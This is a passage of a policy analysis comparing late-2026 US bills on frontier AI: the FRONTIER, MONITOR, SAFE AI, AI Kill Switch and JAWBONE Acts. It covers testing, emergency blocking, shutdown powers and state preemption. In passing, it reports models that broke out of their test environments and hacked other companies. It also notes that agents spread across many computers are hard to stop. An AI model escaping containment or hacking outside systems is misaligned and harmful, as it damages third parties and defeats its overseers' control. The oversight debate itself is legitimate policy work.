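Supporters of strict oversight strongly disliked the draft. Hashim argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, points out that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom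 Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government that is unable to enforce rules against everyone.

Calvin's objection is easy to answer by adding a sentence that tells the judge to consider both kinds of harm. The concern about expertise is more serious. A judge who doesn't have to defer to anyone must decide whether a model could help start an epidemic, probably within days and from evidence that few people understand. Court-appointed experts would help, if the court could find some who take no money from AI companies. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company will revise the clause on state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

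### The three bills of December 2026

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER bill. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

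The table adds the July version of FRONTIER for comparison. "None described" means that Hashim and colleagues (or, for the July bill, the Canary Institute) mention no such provision, though the bill itself may contain one.

| Bill | Who tests, and who decides | Can the government block a model? | Grounds | Deadline and appeal | Ban on political use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | IVOs test the largest developers; Commerce Secretary decides | Yes, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders of 45 and 90 days; quick hearing, with the burden on the government | None described |
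| FRONTIER, revised | IVOs test; regulator in Commerce | Yes | Dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | None described | None described |
| MONITOR | IVOs test; regulator in Commerce | Yes, and no release without approval | Failure to get approval | None described | None described |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside companies test; Commerce Secretary decides | Yes, before release and by emergency order | Unacceptable danger; failure to meet federal standards | None described, though the sponsors promise "due process" | None described |

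The revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have fewer rules to enforce selectively, which should reassure libertarians. Supporters of strict oversight see this as a gap, since a company could publish a weak plan and follow it. The bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. A company worried about retaliation would mainly want to know whether the revision keeps the July version's time limits, hearing and exclusive power. Without them, a power to block "dangerous" models would leave the company little better off than it is now.

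MONITOR would have Congress create a licensing system, which addresses the complaint that the White House built one without Congress. Jain's objection to mandatory licensing applies more directly to this bill than to the other two, as does every libertarian argument about what a gatekeeper can demand. Private auditors would do the testing, which makes a false technical finding less likely, but a developer with a good report would still need an official's approval. If the law sets no deadline, an official can block a model by not answering.

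In August, Schiff signed the senators' letter asking how officials would treat comparable models consistently. He argues for going further because Congress failed to regulate social media and must not fail again. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he calls "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could make a company set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models did something unintended to outsiders, which would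 cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies.

The bill is the best answer to people who think a check before release comes too late. It also gives officials more power over a company than any other bill here. An evaluator working inside the laboratory would see unreleased products and internal disputes, and a limit on growth could make a developer lose its market position even if none of its models were blocked. The company could not hold the evaluator to a plan the company had written, because the government would set the standards.

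The timetable makes this worse, because the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues criticise the wait because AI is advancing so fast. The sequence should trouble civil-liberties groups just as much, since the government could halt models for a year and a half before it had to follow most of its own standards. Congress could fix this by making the hearing and the grounds for an order take effect on the same day as the power.

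Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, raises a related objection. It says that recent proposals in Congress and California assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, but leave open what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone has tried the procedure. In June the government and Anthropic looked at the same bypass and disagreed about whether it was an emergency. Under a statute that says "serious and immediate danger", both could still have believed they were right.

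None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although Republican support had depended on such an override only months earlier. Civil-liberties groups have fought to preserve state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State laws stay in force when a president chooses not to enforce federal ones. But a state attorney general can also want to punish a company for its politics, so a developer with reason to fear Washington would have more officials to worry about. Londoño, who accepts a statute only if it replaces the states' rules, would presumably reject all three bills for that reason alone.

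The sponsors have little time, because any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, so a strict bill will have a better chance in committee, but Trump will be no more likely to sign it. He would give up discretion by signing the July version of FRONTIER. The SAFE AI draft would expand his Commerce Secretary's powers, but it would also impose rules that the AI companies close to Trump may not want.

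### The AI Kill Switch Act and the JAWBONE Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same July day as FRONTIER. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill and the libertarians at *Reason* object to it, the same positions they take on mandatory vetting.

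A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would change little for hosted models. Anthropic already had this ability in June, when it switched off two models within hours. The requirement would matter more for agents spread across many computers, which are harder to find and stop. A strict version could also make it impossible to publish a powerful open model, because the developer could not shut down other people's copies. The political risk lies mostly in who has the authority to order a shutdown and on what evidence, and the law should specify both.

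The JAWBONE Act is the only one of these bills aimed directly at political pressure. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, announced it in October 2025 as a way for Americans to sue when federal officials press technology companies to suppress their speech. The bill grew out of complaints about the Biden administration and social media, but the right to sue could also help a chatbot's users if an official demanded more favorable answers about the president.

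A right to sue alone would not solve the problem of proof that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. The act would do more if officials also had to log their requests to developers, so that a user or reporter could find the relevant one. The act would do little for a company in Anthropic's position in June, because Lutnick's letter concerned who could use a model and did not ask for changes to its output.
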